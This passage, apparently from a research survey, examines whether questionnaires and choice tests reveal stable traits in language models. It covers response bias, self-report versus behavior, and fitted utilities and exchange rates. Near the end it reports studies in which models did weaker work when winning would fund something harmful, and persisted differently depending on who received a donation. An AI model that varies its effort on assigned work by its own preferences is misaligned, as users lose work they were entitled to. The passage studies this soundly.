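METR's typical slope of 0.6 per doubling is about 2.0 per tenfold increase, which is seven times steeper than the slope in this formula. Solving the formula for 50% success gives a horizon of about 100 hours, while solving it for 80% gives less than three seconds. A rise of 0.1 in the log-odds, or two to three percentage points, would multiply the 50% horizon by 2.3, but by only 1.12 with METR's slope. In about half of the job families, the slope was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the data don't determine a horizon for those families.

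In the same data, frontier models from 2025 had nearly the same slope as those from 2023 and 2024 (−0.28 and −0.27). But models with more than 100 billion weights had a statistically significantly steeper slope than smaller ones (−0.32 and −0.23). Assuming a shared slope therefore looks reasonable for comparing generations of frontier models, but less so for comparing large models with small ones.

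Slopes also affect comparisons of progress, because they determine how much the log-odds of success must rise for task length to double. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the length of office tasks models can handle at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, while METR estimates four to seven months for its own tasks. A doubling takes a gain of only 0.08 in log-odds on the office tasks, compared with about 0.6 on METR's. The log-odds of success therefore rose by about 0.35 a year on the office tasks and by 1.0 to 1.8 on METR's.

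## Do questionnaires and choice tests reveal stable traits in language models?

Unlike ability tests, personality questionnaires and choice tests have no right answers. A language model rates how well a statement such as "I worry about things" describes it, or picks one of two outcomes. The researcher then fits a formula that turns many such answers into a few numbers with names like "neuroticism", "risk aversion" or "utility". Whether those names are justified depends on what else could have produced the same answers.

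### From answers to a trait

Psychologists usually score questionnaires with a factor model, in which each answer is a trait multiplied by a loading, plus noise. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, write the answer to item i as

X_i = α_i + λ_i·ξ + ε_i

Here ξ is the respondent's level of a trait such as extraversion, and the loading λ_i sets how strongly the trait affects the answer. The intercept α_i is the expected answer when ξ is zero, and ε_i is noise. Researchers can't observe ξ, so they estimate the loadings from the correlations between answers across many respondents.

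A questionnaire has measurement invariance if, once we know a respondent's level of the trait ξ, knowing their group tells us nothing more about how they will answer. Without this property, the same score can mean different things for a person and a language model.

Suppose a questionnaire has two items, "I am outgoing" and "I am reserved", each rated from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). The second is reverse-worded, so the researcher subtracts its rating from 6 before averaging the two.

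| Respondent | "Outgoing" | "Reserved" | "Reserved", flipped | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Reserved | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Agrees with everything | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Disagrees with everything | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

The last two respondents' answers contain no information about the trait, even though their scores make them look moderately outgoing. Their score depends on the mix of forward-worded and reverse-worded items. With four forward-worded items and one reverse-worded item, the respondent who agrees with everything would score 4.2. Survey researchers call the tendency to agree regardless of content acquiescence, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that its effect in human surveys is around 10%.

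### Agreeing with opposite statements

Researchers found early on that language models can agree with questionnaire items that contradict each other. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave three models a 50-item personality questionnaire and compared their answers with those of about a million people. For each respondent, they took the average score on forward-worded items and subtracted the average on reverse-worded items, whose scores they had flipped. A consistent respondent gets about zero, and one who strongly agrees with everything gets 4. People averaged close to zero, while GPT-4 got 0.6 and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 got about 1.5. GPT-4 scored higher than 89% of the people, which is suggestive but could be chance.

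The researchers also looked for the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). In human samples, the items of a standard 60-item questionnaire form five groups, one per trait. To get varied answers from a single model, the researchers had it answer as 100 different personas, with descriptions such as "I love to hike". None of the models' answers formed the five groups. This may be partly because the descriptions gave too little information about the traits. For example, knowing that someone likes hiking doesn't help much in predicting how much they worry.

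Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured how much of the difference between models comes from response bias. They gave 56 models 29 instruments, five for personality and 24 for attitudes to risk. In their formula, respondent i's answer to item j is

x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ_i is the trait, and b_i is the response bias, a tendency toward the high or low end whatever the item says. The sign k_j is +1 for forward-worded items and −1 for reverse-worded ones.

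If every item is forward-worded, the expected answer is θ_i + b_i, so the data determine only this sum, just as they determined only the product ab in y = abx. Reverse-worded items add a second equation, with expected answer 2m − θ_i + b_i. Half the difference between the forward and reverse averages gives θ_i − m, and half their sum gives m + b_i.

The same reasoning shows what makes respondents differ from one another. Differences in the trait push the forward and reverse averages in opposite directions, while differences in bias push them in the same direction. If trait and bias are independent and there are enough items to average out the noise, the correlation between the two averages is

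ρ = (σ_b² − σ_θ²)/(σ_b² + σ_θ²)

where σ_b² and σ_θ² are the variances of the bias and the trait. The share of the variance due to bias is therefore (1 + ρ)/2.

| Respondents | Correlation across the five traits | Share of variance due to bias |
|---|---|---|
| 20,993 people | −0.69 to −0.82 | 9% to 16% |
| 56 language models | +0.61 to +0.81 | 81% to 90% |

The two columns report the same finding, because the shares are calculated from the correlations. Five of the models each gave the same answer to all 300 personality items, but the correlations were still between +0.55 and +0.74 when those models were excluded. Models often misread reverse-worded items that contain a negation, but leaving these items out changed the results little.

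These shares break down the differences between models, not any one model's answers. If training had made all 56 models equally agreeable, agreeableness would add nothing to those differences, and the bias share would be high even though they all had the trait. However, the models' trait estimates clustered near the midpoint, which is evidence against a strong shared trait.

Some models lean toward the high end of the scale and others toward the low end, so the bias is also not simply a habit of agreeing. Among the open models, the bias was only weakly related to model size. The ten proprietary models had about half the average bias of the open ones (0.23 versus 0.48 on the study's measure). The average of thousands of human respondents scored 0.09, but that is a harsh standard for a single model because opposite biases cancel in the average. Compared with a typical individual, proprietary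 models had about the same bias on agreeableness and conscientiousness and roughly twice as much on openness and extraversion.

### Why high internal consistency can hide the problem

Researchers often defend a questionnaire by its internal consistency, usually measured with Cronbach's α:

α = k·r̄ / (1 + (k − 1)·r̄)

Here k is the number of items and r̄ is the average correlation between pairs of items after flipping. A value above 0.9 is high, but it shows only that something systematic drives the answers, which may not be the trait.

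Suppose respondents to a ten-item questionnaire differ only in response bias, and their raw answers to any two items correlate at 0.61. Meyer and colleagues found this average correlation for models on instruments with few or no reverse-worded items.

| Reverse-worded items out of ten | Average correlation after flipping | α |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
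| 3 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| 5 | −0.07 | −1.74 |

If the respondents differed only in the trait, α would be 0.94 in every row. A questionnaire without reverse-worded items therefore gives the same α in both cases.

Models' real answers followed this pattern closely. Across the 29 instruments, the correlation between the proportion of reverse-worded items and r̄ was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. For models, α was between 0.85 and 0.96 on instruments with few or no reverse-worded items. When the items were balanced, r̄ fell to about zero and α was as low as −0.52. Meyer and colleagues found the same trend with all ten ways they prompted the models.

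### A questionnaire written for language models

Questionnaires written for people might fail because items about parties and worrying don't suit a language model. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) therefore wrote 300 items about model behaviors such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five factors, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

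The result was excellent by internal standards. Every factor had an α of at least 0.93, and separate halves of the runs gave almost identical factors. Forward- and reverse-worded items also agreed well, although few reverse-worded items remained for boldness and verbosity.

Contreras then compared the self-reports with behavior. Each model responded five times to each of 20 everyday prompts. A panel of three AI judges rated all 2,500 responses on the five factors, and 151 people rated 300 of them.

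| Factor | Correlation of self-report with human ratings | Correlation of human with AI ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

Noise in the human ratings limits the correlations in the first column. A measure can't correlate with anything more strongly than the square root of its own reliability, so the highest possible correlations are between about 0.55 and 0.78. Only the correlation for verbosity came close to its limit. The failure on guardedness is the most informative, because people and AI judges agreed best about which models were cautious. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as almost two standard deviations less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

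With only 25 models, the estimates for single factors are imprecise. The 95% interval for responsiveness, for instance, runs from −0.21 to 0.46. The interval for the average is much narrower, from −0.07 to 0.18, so the study is good evidence against a strong general link between self-report and behavior.

The scores also depended on the type of item. Contreras measured the same tendencies with direct statements and with scenarios that offered four possible actions, and the two resulting rankings of the models were unrelated (average correlation −0.07).

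Checking self-reports only against AI judges would have been misleading. Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with AI ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings. The difference was statistically significant in a single test, but 25 models are too few to show that models and AI judges share a bias.

### Is invariance too much to ask?

One reply to these results is that measurement invariance is an unreasonable standard. It requires the whole distribution of answers to match between groups at every level of the trait, and psychologists often find that questionnaires fail this requirement when the groups are people, such as speakers of different languages. Contreras notes that broad personality factors typically fit a strict factor model poorly.

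Metric invariance is a weaker standard that requires only equal loadings, so the groups may differ in α_i and in the noise. It allows researchers to compare how a trait relates to other things in each group, but not the groups' average levels of the trait. The forward–reverse results are hard to reconcile even with this standard. A reverse-worded item should have a loading of the opposite sign to a forward-worded one, but among the 56 models, the main source of variation moved both kinds of answer in the same direction.

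Ranking models requires only that their order stay stable across conditions. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models scenarios with two defensible options that represent different cultural values. Changing the role, topic, language or temperature (the randomness of the model's output) could shift scores by more than 20% of the scale, but the models stayed in broadly the same order. The ranking can therefore be useful even when the scores are not comparable across conditions.

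A stable ranking can also come from a stable bias. Didenko and colleagues point out that if the answer that counts toward the score always appears in the same position, a model's preference for that position adds a constant to its score. They also cite a study in which models' answers to a values questionnaire barely correlated (median 0.04) with the values expressed in their free-text responses to situations.

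### Utilities fitted to choices

Choice tests avoid rating scales by asking which of two outcomes a model prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this for 23 models and 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to a devastating asteroid impact. They fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome varies from one choice to the next around a mean μ, with standard deviation σ. The outcome with the higher utility at that moment wins, so

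P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y)/√(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, x wins 84% of the time.

As with ability scores, the choices don't determine the scale's zero or unit, so the fit can't show whether a model likes both outcomes or dislikes both. The formula also assumes that the two utilities vary independently. If they tend to rise and fall together, the fit can only account for this by adjusting the means and variances.

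The order of the utilities is easier to determine than the sizes of the gaps between them, which are estimated from inconsistency in the model's choices. If a model always picks x over y, we can infer that x has the higher utility, but not by how much. For example, if it picks x in all 20 trials, every gap above about 1.33, measured in units of √(σ_x² + σ_y²), falls within the likelihood cut-off of 1.92. The likelihood profile is one-sided, like the one for the floor E. Comparisons with outcomes between x and y can narrow the range, but only if the model's choices in those comparisons sometimes vary.

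Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' choices were more coherent. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of options formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' held-out choices better. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60% of the time.

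The study's most striking results are exchange rates. For each kind of good, the researchers fitted the utility of N units as

U(N) = a·ln N + b

If two goods have the same a, one unit of the first is worth e^((b₁ − b₂)/a) units of the second. This ratio does not depend on the zero or unit of the utility scale, so it is a better candidate for a real property than the utilities are. But the exponential magnifies small errors. With a = 0.5, increasing b₁ − b₂ from 1.15 to 1.35 raises the ratio from about 10 to about 15. For GPT-4o, the fit implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life.

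### Rewording, reordering and a change of setting

For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities remained highly correlated across different versions of the questions. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, relabeled the options, and placed the questions after long software logs.

The order of the options mattered more. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked option A in either order. It always chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a model forced to choose expresses indifference by always picking A. They average over both orders, which turns such answers into a 50% preference. Averaging made the utilities better at predicting held-out choices, which supports their view.

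But a model with a weak preference could show the same pattern. Suppose a model prefers x by 0.5 in the units above, while a bias toward the first option adds 3 to whichever outcome comes first. The model picks x almost every time when it comes first and only 0.6% of the time when it comes second, an average of 50.3%. Without the bias, it would pick x 69% of the time. Swapping the options exposes the bias, as adding reverse-worded items does, but it doesn't recover the preference that the bias concealed.

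Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models make the same choices while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models ranked 50 outcomes in broadly the same order across these settings, but the exchange rates changed by a median factor of 2.47. A change of that size would turn an exchange rate of 10 in one setting into about 4 or 25 in another.

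The models also compared 15 countries on qualities such as "better vibes" and life expectancy. Of 300 comparisons between two settings, 37% showed a statistically significant difference, whereas chance alone would produce about 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the setting and Llama 3.1 8B the least, so greater capability doesn't guarantee more stable preferences.

These results show that a utility fitted to a model's answers to questions asked outside any task poorly predicts the choices the model makes during a task. They don't prove that models have no preferences of their own, because a model writing a video script may choose what suits the script.

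### Risk preferences

Fitting a risk preference also requires an assumption about how utility depends on money. A common assumption is u(x) = x^r. The chooser is risk averse if r is below 1, cares only about the average payoff if r equals 1, and is risk seeking if r is above 1.

A risk-neutral model choosing between a sure amount and a 50% chance of $100 switches to the sure amount when it reaches $50. Suppose the model also leans toward whichever option is labeled B, by enough to move the switch by $10. If the gamble is always option B, the model switches at $60 and the fitted r is 1.36, so it looks risk-seeking. If the gamble is always option A, the same model switches at $40 and r is 0.76, so it looks risk-averse.

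Evidence from Meyer and colleagues suggests this danger is real. On the same measure as before, response bias was larger on their risk instruments (0.51) than on their personality instruments (0.30). When the risky option appeared under both labels, models' choices had little or no internal consistency.

One of their choice tasks, Decisions from Description, is flawed, though, because the position of the risky option depended on whether the gambles involved gains or losses. Many people avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses. A model with that preference would pick the same label throughout, and the analysis would count its preference as bias.

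Several 2026 studies fit risk parameters to language models. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) cites one by Buchanan and Foster that estimates risk preferences from models' choice probabilities. Using probabilities avoids the noise of counting individual answers, but a model's bias toward one label would distort the probabilities too. Any such study therefore needs to vary the label and position of the risky option independently of the payoffs.

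### New tasks and real effort

Abels and colleagues tested whether fitted preferences carry over to new tasks. They gave models 24 personas with different priorities and had them play three games in which self-interest conflicts with a shared good. Their formula assigns value to the player's own payoff, the other player's payoff, equality and the environment. It also includes constants for imperfect decisions, because a player who exhausts a shared resource could be selfish or have failed to plan ahead.

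These extra constants can be hard to tell apart. One is a discount factor, which sets how much future rounds count, and another is the probability of planning only one round ahead. A discount factor of zero gives the same choices as always planning only one round ahead.

Preferences fitted to 15 standard tests did not consistently predict how the models played three games, but preferences fitted to one game were somewhat predictive of play in the other two. The models had the same personas in the tests and the games, so the persona instructions alone can't explain this difference.

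*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether fitted utilities predict effort. For seven models, the utilities predicted held-out choices with 94% accuracy. Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in one version and the bottom third in the other.

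AI judges blind to the outcomes preferred the work written for the favored outcome 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). Larger utility gaps made no difference. Work written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of the time, so the models could do better work and the judges could detect the improvement.

The fitted utilities did not predict effort on these tasks, but this doesn't show that the choices were meaningless. A human translator can also prefer one charity to another and work equally hard for both. Some consequences did affect the models' work. When winning would fund something harmful, their work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work for which the researchers had mentioned no outcome. *Value Leakage* (2026) likewise reports that models' persistence in a task depended on who would receive the donation it earned.
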